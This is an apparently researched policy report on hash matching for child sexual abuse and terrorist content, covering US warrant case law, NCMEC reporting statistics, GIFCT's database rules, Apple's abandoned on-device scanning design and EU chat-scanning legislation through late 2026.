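Once a company has searched a file, police may repeat its search without a warrant but may not go further. Lawyers call this the private search doctrine. If an employee opened the picture, an officer may open it too. Appeal courts disagree about a file that software has matched to a known hash but that no employee has looked at:

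- *United States v. Ackerman* (Tenth Circuit, 2016). AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four. The court held that NCMEC was a government body or agent and had gone further than AOL. It did not decide whether NCMEC could have opened the matched image alone.
- *United States v. Reddick* (Fifth Circuit, 2018). Police opened files that PhotoDNA had matched. The court allowed it, reasoning that the officer only confirmed what the match had already shown.
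- *United States v. Miller* (Sixth Circuit, 2020). The court asked whether the match made it virtually certain that the file showed what a Google employee had seen on an earlier occasion. It held that it did. Miller had not disputed that Google's hashing was reliable.
- *United States v. Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021). Google's staff had seen matching images before but had not opened Wilson's copies. The court required a warrant, because the investigator who opened them learned more than Google's report had told him.
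- *United States v. Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024). The court agreed with *Wilson* that police needed a warrant, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

The reasoning in *Miller* depends on how much a match proves, and a perceptual match proves less than a cryptographic one. A defendant who challenged a perceptual hash's reliability would have a stronger argument than Miller did, particularly now that independent researchers have found false matches in PhotoDNA.

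Since *Ackerman*, NCMEC has not opened files in reports for American police unless the company says that an employee viewed them or that they were publicly available. Police often get a warrant even where their local courts might not require one, because opening a file without a required warrant could ruin the case. Grossman and colleagues heard of no judge refusing such a warrant, so the rule delays investigations more than it blocks them. Some Task Forces apply for hundreds of warrants at once, and an officer may still wait for one only to find that the file is a well-known meme.

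NCMEC told the researchers that in 2023 it sent the Task Forces 591,917 reports that it considered actionable and that contained at least one file.

| Files the company had viewed, or that were public | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 304,435 | 51% |
| Some | 50,031 | 8% |
| None | 237,451 | 40% |

Companies have reasons not to have staff view the files they report. One employee said that every viewing is a separate harm to the child and that the work burns out experienced moderators. Hash matching is useful largely because nobody has to look at a known image again. But if nobody at the company views the file before reporting it, NCMEC cannot check it, and police may have to wait for a warrant. Human review therefore makes a report more useful even when the company has little doubt about what the file shows.

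The CyberTipline form has a box for whether someone viewed the entire file. Some companies tick it when an employee viewed a matching image years earlier, so federal investigators may seek a warrant even when the box is ticked. Another company leaves it empty for videos because its moderators stop watching as soon as they see abuse.

NCMEC has been working on a partial solution for known material. If an unopened file matches one that NCMEC has already lawfully viewed, police could open the older copy without a warrant. This cannot help with a new image, whether generated or photographed, because no older copy exists. The arguments in *Reddick* and *Miller* would not easily cover a new image either, since both relied on an earlier viewing of the same picture. If a classifier flags a new image and no one at the company looks at it, police will probably need a warrant to open it.

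### What the report counts measure

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, 20.5 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. In a letter to the Senate, Meta (2026) says that it worked with NCMEC on batching, which combines reports of the same viral image into one, and that this contributed significantly to the drop in 2024. The drop therefore does not mean that abuse nearly halved. Facebook and Instagram sent 29.3 million reports in 2023, and all of Meta's services sent nearly 11 million in 2025. That decline of more than 18 million is larger than the fall in the CyberTipline's total.

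The small increase in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The 2025 total includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI division, nearly all of which Amazon later judged to be false positives. Without them, the total would have been about 20.2 million, slightly below the 2024 figure. The REPORT Act also raised the count by requiring companies to report more kinds of offence. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% in a year, to 1.4 million.

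The number of reports also doesn't equal the number of offenders or children. Belgian police received more than 500 reports about the same person within five months. A user who tries to upload one file 60 times may generate 60 reports. A single report can also contain many files. The 36.2 million reports from 2023 contained 105.7 million files, and the 21.3 million from 2025 contained 61.8 million.

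Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, examines reports from 1998 to 2023 and disputes the common claim that online exploitation has exploded. Over the last decade of that period, reports and social media accounts both rose in a roughly straight line. Grimm concludes that the growth in users largely explains the growth in reports, and finds no significant effect from the Covid-19 pandemic. Any two steadily rising quantities will correlate, so the pattern does not prove that the extra users produced the extra reports, but it does show that report counts alone are poor evidence of a worsening problem.

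Grimm also compared the counts that seven companies published with NCMEC's figures for the same companies. About half of the wider group of organisations in the study released meaningful and reasonably accurate data. The others published nothing relevant or published data with serious errors.

Even reports with little value take effort to process. Grossman and colleagues learned that NCMEC had recently received more than a million reports in one day because of a viral meme, and coped only because its software could group the copies. They warned that a million different AI-generated images would have been unmanageable with the technology NCMEC then had. Grouping, like hash matching, depends on images being repeated, so it would not help with a million unique images.

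### The 2026 Senate inquiry

In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight companies that had together sent 81% of the previous year's reports. He acted on a letter from NCMEC, which complained that many companies publicise how many reports they send without disclosing that millions lack basic information. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation, Presses Tech* (2026) summarises NCMEC's criticism, most of which concerned ordinary social and messaging platforms. The eight companies also included Amazon's AI division and xAI, whose reports had often lacked details of the user.

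The inquiry brought changes within months. In August NCMEC wrote that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

| Company | Reports in 2025 | NCMEC's complaints | Changes described in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Poor quality in reports of enticement and trafficking; duplicates; violent content unrelated to child exploitation | More notes to explain the context; a fix for duplicates; new training on reports of suicidal children |
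| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routine reports of content unrelated to child exploitation | Far fewer such reports; meetings with NCMEC every two weeks |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Too little substance in reports about chats | More chat history; evidence that the offender knew the child's age |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Chat logs with no account or location details; reports of adult pornography and gore | Account and location details; fewer unrelated reports |
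| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Location information in 4% of reports, down from 35% in 2024 | Location and account details in more reports; about 7,000 old reports sent again |

These complaints are not equally informative. Grindr's figures cover all its reports and show a clear decline. NCMEC said that police could not act on more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on, but police seldom give feedback, and the reports they comment on may not be typical. TikTok's problem was closer to the over-reporting described in the Stanford study. When NCMEC raised it, TikTok reportedly said that it had higher priorities and did not know when it would fix the problem.

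Meta disputed NCMEC's portrayal of it but accepted several of the faults. It said that the duplicates came from an expansion of scanning on Instagram in mid-2025, that the violent content came from a technical error in how its software bundled files, and that it had fixed both problems. NCMEC had also complained about a classifier that Meta uses to estimate users' ages and find children who claim to be adults. Meta's reports had not explained the estimate well enough for police to persuade a judge to let them seek more records. The company rewrote the explanation and began including at least 30 messages from the conversation in reports based on text, in case the child had mentioned their real age.

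Meta's reply partly blamed NCMEC. The REPORT Act had led to a surge in enticement reports, many of them about sexual messages with no sign of a more serious offence. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC agreed on a separate category for these, so that NCMEC could mark them as informational. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was still sending them straight to the Task Forces. According to Meta, fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the Task Forces by about 45%. If that is right, NCMEC's software caused a large part of the burden that police attributed to poor reporting.

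The August account comes from the office of the senator who led the inquiry and includes few figures that can be compared with 2025. NCMEC's approval is still some evidence of progress, because NCMEC made the original complaints. The best measure of progress comes from Grindr, which had already resent 7,000 reports with better location data and promised to do the same for about 54,000 more. If all of these date from 2025, they amount to a little over half of the reports that lacked a location that year.

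Any of the companies could reverse these changes without breaking the reporting law, because section 2258A still does not require the details they have added. In March 2026, Shehan asked the Senate to pass the STOP CSAM Act, which would make companies report more about the identity and location of the children involved.

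## The terrorism hash database run by GIFCT

Technology companies also share hashes of terrorist content, although they have no agreed legal definition of terrorism to apply. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs the shared database. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. These represented roughly 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDF files.

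The missing definition causes a problem that hardly arises with CSAM, which is illegal almost regardless of who posts it or why. An execution video that is propaganda when a supporter of the group posts it may be lawful evidence when a human rights organisation does. Both copies have the same hash, so platforms cannot use a match to distinguish them.

### How companies share and use hashes

When moderators at a company find a recruitment video, the company hashes it, checks that it meets GIFCT's inclusion rules and adds the hash to the database. The company can also attach labels for the kind of content, the group behind it and the behaviour involved, such as recruitment or a threat. The entry contains no information about the user who uploaded the video.

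If a second company finds a match on its own service, GIFCT expects someone there to review the file and decide under the company's own rules whether to remove it. A new hash never triggers automatic removal on another member's platform, but GIFCT does not dictate how members use the hashes, so whether a person reviews a match depends on each company's practice.

Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement have access to the database. The organization had 39 members at the end of 2025 and 44 by November 2026, according to GIFCT (2026). Not all of them use the database. The 2025 report lists 23 names, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord and Zoom, as connected or in the process of connecting. X, formerly Twitter, was on the previous year's list but left GIFCT in 2025, saying it would focus on its own safety work.

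Thorley (2023), in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, explains that the database combines exact hashes such as MD5 with perceptual ones such as PDQ and PhotoDNA. An item can therefore have several hashes, which helps explain why the database has about six per distinct item. For PDFs, GIFCT extracts the text and uses a method that gives similar passages similar hashes. Thorley, then GIFCT's director of technology, called audio a gap that still needed filling.

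### What may go on the list

At first, members could add only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIS. This meant companies didn't have to agree on their own definition of terrorism, but it excluded material from far-right attackers. GIFCT acknowledges a bias towards Islamist extremism in counterterrorism as a whole and gives this as one reason for widening its rules.

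GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out three ways for content to qualify. A group on the UN's consolidated sanctions list may have produced it, or the perpetrator or an accomplice may have made it in an attack for which GIFCT activated its emergency procedure. Otherwise, it must meet four conditions:

1. The producer is not a government body, such as a state's army.
2. The content carries a recognisable sign of a violent extremist group or ideology, such as a logo or slogan.
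3. Hatred of people for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, is central to the group's ideology.
4. The content itself calls for violence in support of that ideology.

According to the document, GIFCT also wanted to cover attackers' manifestos, branded publications and web addresses that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism has flagged. GIFCT (2021) had argued for adding manifestos because the earlier rules missed them.

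These four conditions replace a general definition of terrorism with features that a moderator can look for. They also exclude some contested cases, including propaganda from a national army, however violent, and calls for violence with no identifying symbol.

The labels still require judgement. About 92% of hashes had a behavioural label at the end of 2025. Of those labels, three quarters were for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats. Whether a post glorifies an attack often depends on the caption or the account that posted it, neither of which is part of the hash.

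### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live. Other people copied and edited the footage, and within days GIFCT's members had hashed more than 800 visually distinct versions of it.

A version that differed too much from those already in the database needed its own hash, so someone had to find it first. Once one company had found it and shared its hash, the others could look for it without waiting for their own moderators or users to notice it.

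The gunman's video did not qualify under the rules because he did not belong to a group on the UN list, so the companies needed a separate label for it. Later in 2019, GIFCT extended the rules to cover footage that attackers make of their own violence.

By the end of 2025, 90,772 hashes had the Christchurch label, nearly 4% of the database. This count does not measure how many versions of the video existed, since one version can have several hashes. It also does not measure how many copies people tried to upload, since one hash can match any number of uploads.

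The response to the Christchurch attack video is encouraging for hash sharing because companies kept adding hashes of new versions to the database as they found them. But every version came from the same footage, so a moderator who had seen one could easily recognise the next. A generated video of an imaginary attack has no original footage that would help moderators recognise it.

### Incidents since Christchurch

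GIFCT turned the improvised response to the Christchurch attack into a standing procedure, the Incident Response Framework. It has activated the framework 35 times, counting the Christchurch response as the prototype, and 14 of those activations were in 2025. Members shared information about 113 violent incidents that year, most of which did not lead to an activation.

Only two of the 14 activations made an attacker's footage eligible for the database: the stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, in May and in Odintsovo, near Moscow, in December. In the other cases, GIFCT gave members support such as briefings and background research. Some of those attackers had a large online presence but had not filmed their violence, and in other cases the facts were still unclear.

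The number of hashes varies enormously between attacks:

| Attack | Year | Hashes at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Udaipur, India | 2022 | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand | 2019 | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, United States | 2022 | 46,280 |
| Halle, Germany | 2019 | 32,258 |
| Odintsovo, Russia | 2025 | 6,652 |
| Pirkkala, Finland | 2025 | 99 |
| Louisville, United States | 2023 | 3 |

The attacks in Udaipur, Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle account for about 95% of the hashes with an incident label. A low number of hashes for an incident could mean that little footage circulated, that people edited it less, or that few companies contributed hashes. GIFCT does not publish enough detail to show which explanation is right.

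Since September 2025, GIFCT has used the term "Perpetrator Content Incident" for an activation that allows members to share hashes of an attacker's footage. Each one requires a formal decision by the operating board, which in 2026 consisted of Meta, Microsoft, YouTube, Discord and Twitch. Two separate GIFCT notices, both titled *Incident Response* (2026), record activations after attacks in Rome in September 2026 and in Kuching, Malaysia, in October. GIFCT ended each activation the following day. By November, it was reporting a record number of activations for the year.

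### Criticism and the START review

GIFCT publishes its inclusion rules, but outsiders can see little of how members apply them. For example, GIFCT consulted people it describes as leading experts to choose manifestos, and two such experts helped it choose neo-Nazi and white supremacist publications. The published rules don't identify the experts or the works they chose.

The entries are even harder to check. NCMEC reviews each image repeatedly and keeps the files, so Concentrix could audit its list. At GIFCT, a single member can add a hash, and GIFCT does not store the original. Members delete the originals when their own retention periods end, and may then choose to remove the hashes too. If they don't, an auditor may have nothing to compare the hashes with.

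Feedback from other members could catch some mistakes, but only about 2% of hashes have received any. Most of that feedback agrees with the original entry, which is mildly reassuring about the hashes members have checked. However, members did not choose those hashes at random, so the entries for the other 98% could be more or less accurate.

Critics also worry about lawful posts. In October 2025 the Global Network Initiative, which works on freedom of expression and privacy in the technology industry, held a discussion of shared databases. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises several concerns:

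- Countries define terrorism differently, and a database built for one purpose may gradually expand to others.
- Platforms may permanently delete material that could have served as evidence.
- Wrongful removals are more likely to affect Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages.
- Small companies may lack the staff to review matches properly.

Participants wanted independent oversight and a way for users to challenge removals. Wrongful removals are a plausible risk, particularly for journalists and researchers who repost extremist footage, but how often matches lead to them is unknown. Participants did not estimate this, and GIFCT's annual report gives no figure.

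In reply, a participant in the same discussion argued that refusing to share hashes would probably create greater human rights risks, especially for the protection of children and the prevention of violence. There are also arguments against publishing everything about such a system. BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, has warned that too much detail about the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme could help people manipulate it or encourage governments to demand user data. BSR suggested giving some information only to selected outsiders, which would address the concern about manipulation while still allowing an audit.

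GIFCT commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, which made 47 recommendations in 2021. GIFCT (2022) reports that by the end of 2022 it had taken over management of the database from Meta, adopted a human rights policy and reviewed a sample of hashes for the first time. Talks on legal exemptions for material with value as evidence were still under way, and GIFCT had postponed a decision on how to measure the database's use.

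In 2024 a working group led by a research body, the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), reviewed the database. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* describes the group's remit as examining the inclusion rules, finding gaps and suggesting how to expand them. The group planned about five meetings between April and October. Company representatives and experts from six government and civil society organisations took part. The resulting report, listed in VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, made recommendations on transparency and accuracy. According to GIFCT, it also covered how members used the database and how well it worked. The review provided useful outside scrutiny of the system, but it did not check individual files as Concentrix's audit did.

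GIFCT (2025) promised to implement the recommendations during 2025. Its annual report for that year describes continuing work on data quality but does not list the recommendations GIFCT carried out. The report still links to the inclusion rules of December 2022, and the share of hashes with feedback did not rise. Members added about 123,500 hashes during the year, yet the number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000. Members may have added mostly new versions of listed items, or removals may have offset the additions.

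It is also unclear how much the database achieves. *Combating Terrorist-Related Content Through AI and Information Sharing* (Heller, 2019), published in April 2019, a month after the Christchurch attack, devoted a section to whether it was effective. Thorley wrote in 2023 that counting hashes was not enough to show the database's value. The 2025 figures still cover hashes, labels and feedback, but not how many matches companies found or what they did about them. A 2026 report that GIFCT produced with the British Home Office found terrorist material still available on file-sharing services despite hash matching and other controls. This shows that the controls are incomplete, but not how much worse the problem would be without them.

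### AI-generated propaganda

Members can hash a generated image in the same way as a photograph. But GIFCT's rules depend heavily on who made the content, which is a problem when sympathisers can produce convincing propaganda themselves. A poster generated by ISIS qualifies because ISIS is on the sanctions list, while a similar poster generated by an unconnected admirer would apparently have to qualify under the four conditions. An admirer's generated re-creation of the Christchurch attack would not count as the attacker's own footage, although it might still qualify if it had extremist symbols and called for violence.

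In December 2025 a GIFCT working group published a report on AI, GIFCT (2025). It described extremists using generative models to translate propaganda, produce it in bulk and alter it to avoid moderation. It also covered chatbots that imitate extremists and the use of AI to plan attacks. The group made three main proposals:

| Proposal | Timescale | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared online hub for threat indicators, research and test scenarios | Near term | GIFCT's members' portal, Compass, is in use and offers more than 160 resources, but GIFCT has not announced the full hub |
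| A system for tracing how propaganda and recruitment move between platforms without identifying users | Medium term | A 2026 working group was due to discuss it |
| Research, policy work and support for regions with fewer safety tools | Long term | Continuing work with no single product |

None of these is a new way to hash synthetic propaganda. Compass could help moderators recognise a new style or slogan, but it does not detect images automatically. Tracing propaganda between platforms might reveal a coordinated campaign even if every image were different, but it would require companies to share more than hashes, which would raise greater privacy concerns.

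GIFCT is moving toward sharing more than hashes. In 2025 it drafted a non-disclosure agreement that would let members share other kinds of information about threats, and it expected members to adopt the agreement in 2026. GIFCT's *Year Six Working Groups* describes a 2026 group on "moving beyond hashing", with sessions on audio, web addresses and how users move between services. There was no separate AI group that year. Researchers gave a briefing on AI and extremism at the November 2026 members' meeting, but GIFCT's account of the meeting does not mention a detector for synthetic propaganda.

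## Matching in private messages: Apple's plan and the European rules

Hash lists such as NCMEC's and GIFCT's are useful only to a company that can read its users' files. End-to-end encryption prevents this because the sender's phone scrambles each message with a key that only the devices in the conversation have, and the company's servers pass on the scrambled version. CADE's *European Parliament moves to exclude encrypted chats from voluntary message scanning* gives WhatsApp and Messenger as examples of services that use it.

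The company cannot compare the photographs people send each other with a hash list. Hashing the encrypted files would not help, because the keys change and the same photograph becomes different random-looking data each time someone sends it. The company can still act if a recipient reports a message, and it can check unencrypted parts of the service, such as profile pictures.

On-device scanning, also called client-side scanning, moves the comparison to the user's phone, which has a readable copy of the picture before encryption and after decryption. The company's servers still cannot read the message, but software on the phone can alert someone outside the conversation to what a picture shows, which is why critics say the conversation is no longer private.

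Apple tried to avoid two problems in deciding where such a system should keep its hash list. If the phone had a readable copy, offenders could find out which of their images were on it. If the phone instead sent the hash of every picture to the company, the company would learn something about every picture.

### Apple's 2021 design

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check American users' photographs on their devices as they uploaded them to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The plan did not cover messages. iCloud Photos was not end-to-end encrypted at the time, so Apple could have checked the pictures on its own servers, as other companies did. But checking on the device could also work for encrypted services, and much of the argument was about that possibility.

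The phone would first compute a NeuralHash of each photograph. A neural network reduces the picture to a set of numbers, and Apple trained it to give almost the same numbers for different versions of one picture. A second step turns the numbers into a 96-bit hash. Unlike PDQ matching, which tolerates some differing bits, Apple's design matched two versions of a picture only if their hashes were identical.

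Apple would also put the hash list on every phone in blinded form, with each entry encrypted using a secret key that stayed on Apple's servers. Every photograph's hash would lead to an entry in the list, whether or not the photograph was known CSAM. The phone would use that entry to encrypt a small file called a safety voucher, which contained a low-resolution copy of the picture. Apple could open the voucher only if the photograph's hash was on the list. The phone's owner could not read the list or see whether anything had matched.

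A single match still would not let Apple see the picture, because each voucher had a second layer of encryption. The phone would split the key to this layer into pieces and put one piece in each voucher, and Apple would need pieces from 30 matching vouchers to rebuild the key. Apple's servers would then recheck the matches with a second hash before an employee looked at the low-resolution copies. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

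In a security review published that month, Apple reported three false matches among 100 million innocent photographs. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year. At one in a million, someone with 100,000 photographs would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one false match. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶³.

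Matching errors are not always independent, since a person may keep hundreds of similar pictures. The threshold also meant that someone with 29 known abuse images would have gone unreported.

### Why Apple dropped the plan

Child-protection groups saw Apple's plan as a way to find known images without anyone looking through the rest of a user's photographs. John Clark, then NCMEC's chief executive, called it a game changer. Apple reported very little CSAM, so it had much to gain from better detection.

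More than 90 privacy groups asked Apple to abandon the plan, as ITPro's *More than 90 global privacy groups urge Apple to abandon CSAM surveillance* reports. They feared, among other things, that governments would make Apple search for other kinds of image. Apple promised to refuse such requests and said it would flag only images that clearinghouses in more than one country had supplied, so that no single government could add a picture by controlling one organisation.

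Those promises were hard for users to verify, because blinding hides the list from them as well as from offenders. Apple offered to let auditors check where the entries came from and let users confirm that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. These checks would have made secret additions harder, but they could not stop a government from requiring them by law. The 2022 paper on re-purposing client-side scanning examined how someone who added entries to a hash list could use the system to watch chosen physical locations.

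In October 2021, fourteen cryptographers and security researchers, including Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, published a broader objection. They argued that scanning on devices amounts to bulk interception spread across every phone, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026). By then, researchers had also produced unrelated images with the same NeuralHash. Apple intended its second hash to catch such false matches, but the discovery weakened confidence in the first.

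Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos. It explained its decision more fully in a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted it to scan for abuse imagery. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's stored photographs would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to bulk surveillance. Apple had tried to answer this argument from critics when it designed the system, but by 2023 it had largely accepted it.

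Apple kept Communication Safety, which warns children about nude pictures on their devices without reporting anyone. After the EU's member states agreed on a new position on scanning, Tsai (2025) wondered in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* whether this feature would satisfy the rules. A reader replied that it protects children from nudity, while the European proposal is meant to catch adults who share CSAM.

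### The European exemption lapses and returns

In the United States, companies may search their users' messages for CSAM without special permission. In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail. Companies therefore need an exemption to scan private messages voluntarily. A temporary regulation provided one in 2021, and lawmakers later extended it to 3 April 2026.

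The European Commission proposed another two years. On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter extension, to August 2027, that left out encrypted messages, according to its release *Child sexual abuse online*. Parliament and the member states could not agree, and on 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to a later release with the same main title. Patrick Breyer, a former member of Parliament whom Tsai quotes, says members had first voted against automated assessment of unknown content by a majority of one.

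The exemption then expired. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue their voluntary measures, according to apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026). That statement does not show how much they continued to scan private messages.

In July the member states, through the Council of the EU, sent Parliament a new version. In the first vote, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. But rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of 360, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), so the proposal survived. Parliament then amended it to exclude messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".

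The Council accepted the amendment on 23 July. Hungary voted against and Belgium abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). France voted in favour but complained that the wording on encryption was very broad. In that wording, the words "will be" appear to rule out scanning a picture on the phone before the app encrypts it, as well as breaking the encryption afterwards. WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

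The new exemption, Regulation 2026/1881, applies until 3 April 2028 and covers known material, new material and the solicitation of children (grooming). The text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) lets a company report a match with a verified hash automatically. For new material or suspected grooming, a person must confirm the finding before the company reports it. That review could also mean that American police don't need a warrant if the case reaches them. Companies must also consult data-protection authorities about their technology and publish its false-positive figures.

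### The permanent regulation

The permanent regulation is still being negotiated, and the competing versions differ in what they require. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to search for known material, new material and grooming. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the proposal included on-device scanning of encrypted messages, which both Parliament and the member states later rejected.

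In November 2025 the Council dropped compulsory scanning. It wanted to make the exemption for voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages permanent, according to the Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position*. A leaked German diplomatic cable from November 2026 shows how much the governments still disagreed about the scope:

| Position | Material | Whose messages |
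|---|---|---|
| At least nine governments | Known, new and grooming | Any user's |
| Several other governments | Known and new | Any user's |
| Some other governments | Known only | Any user's |
| Parliament's negotiators | Known only | Specific users', with a judge's approval |

Parliament also wants compulsory detection orders against suspects instead of permanent voluntary scanning. One compromise under discussion would combine voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, because the dispute was over whether to use mass surveillance or targeted searches, and the compromise would use both.

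The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out end-to-end encrypted messages, but Ireland, which chairs the Council, has proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit on-device scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Member states' ambassadors discussed the regulation on 2 December, and the final round of talks is due on 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption continues until 2028.

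### Who supports scanning and who opposes it

The IWF and other groups called for a lasting legal basis for voluntary detection in the IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), two days before the exemption expired. The IWF (2026) says that in February it joined 108 other organisations in calling for a strong permanent regulation. It argues that hash matching does not view personal content because the software only checks whether a number is in a database.

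The IWF's *Separating fact from fiction* adds that two files match if their signatures match. This claim overstates the reliability of perceptual hashes, which are designed to match files that differ.

In a joint opinion of July 2022, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the Commission's original plan could lead to indiscriminate scanning of almost all electronic communications. They were particularly concerned about errors in detecting new material and recommended removing the grooming provisions.

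Many cryptographers oppose general scanning even for known images. In September 2025, Bart Preneel, co-author of the large PhotoDNA test, and nearly 500 other scientists and researchers from 34 countries signed a letter objecting to the EU's scanning proposal, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. The signatories said that no filter could detect known and new CSAM accurately enough for hundreds of millions of users, as quoted in Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*.

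By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed another letter. They called perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and warned that attackers could cause false matches against innocent users (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026). They support Parliament's plan to limit searches to suspects identified by a judicial authority.

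The letter also warned that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose millions of people's private information. That rate is far higher than the false-match rates in the independent PhotoDNA tests, so the warning applies better to weaker tools than to careful hash matching. In its 2023 response to an earlier scientists' letter, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said that critics had predicted a "false positive apocalypse" from PhotoDNA and that none had followed. Experience on large platforms supports this, though a possible exception is the company that gained an eight-month backlog within 90 minutes.

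Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose abuse images have circulated online, objected to the 2023 letter for another reason. In *We Are Those Children*, the group wrote that the scientists appeared not to have consulted survivors. Each shared image also violates the privacy of the child in it, so the objection is about whose privacy counts, which more accurate software would not settle.

### New images in private messages

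Realistic generated images count as abuse material under the temporary exemption, which uses a definition from a 2011 directive that includes realistic images of a child. But a hash list on a phone, like one on a server, would miss a newly generated image. Finding it would take a classifier, which would strengthen the objections to scanning private messages. CDT's *Letter from Public Interest Technologists* (2023) described detection of new material as far from reliable enough to use safely, and said it inherently requires some tolerance for errors.

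Even a small error rate matters because abuse material is a tiny share of private messages. EDRi's *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages* (2026), a letter from digital-rights campaigners, cites Commission data in which 0.000002735% of scanned content was illegal, or about one item in 37 million. At that rate, a billion items would include about 27 illegal ones. A classifier that found all 27 and wrongly flagged one innocent item in a million would produce about 1,000 false positives, so about 97% of its flags would be wrong. The true share may be higher, since scanning misses some illegal material, but it would have to be many times higher to change the result much.

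EDRi also says that scanning tools are wrong 13% to 20% of the time. This probably means that 13% to 20% of flagged items were not abusive. If the tools were wrong about that share of everything scanned, nearly every flag would be wrong, and there would be too many for anyone to review.

Apple's safeguards would not carry over easily to a classifier. Apple could open a voucher only if the photograph's hash was on a list of reviewed images, and a classifier has no such list. A threshold of 30 flags would also protect people less, because a classifier that misjudges one family beach photograph may misjudge the rest of the album. To find the mistakes, someone would have to look at the flagged pictures, many of which would be private pictures of children or young-looking adults that nobody outside the conversation had seen.

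Parliament would avoid this by limiting detection to known material, which excludes classifiers. Matching could then detect a generated image in a suspect's messages only after someone had found it elsewhere, confirmed it was illegal and added its hash to a list.

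## Adding synthetic images to hash lists once they are found

A hotline that finds a synthetic image can hash it like any other, as the IWF already does. How much this helps depends on whether people keep sharing the same image or generate new ones.

### How the IWF assesses an AI image

The Internet Watch Foundation does not need to find out how a picture was made before adding it to its main Hash List, because British law treats realistic synthetic images like photographs. It puts cartoons and other pictures that do not look like photographs on a separate list.

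According to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, an assessor looks at the picture, grades its severity and records the apparent age and sex of each child. Software stores these details with the hash. A quality team of five, who answer to a different director from the rest of the hotline, checks the assessments for accuracy and consistency.

The details also include whether an image is AI-generated, but analysts apply that label only when the source or the file's metadata shows it. Some synthetic images are therefore probably listed as photographs. This doesn't affect matching, but it probably makes counts of AI images too low.

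Companies elsewhere can use the recorded details to select hashes that fit their own laws. This matters most for wholly synthetic images, which are not illegal everywhere. In 2025 Europol supported an operation in 19 countries against a group that shared wholly AI-generated CSAM. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, Europol said that a lack of national laws made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

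Some pictures that offenders share are legal, even in Britain. In January 2026 IWF analysts found 16 images that a dark-web user claimed to have made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool. The IWF could not verify the claim. Analysts judged three of the images illegal and eight others "exploitative", a category for material that sexualises or victimises a child without clearly breaking the law.

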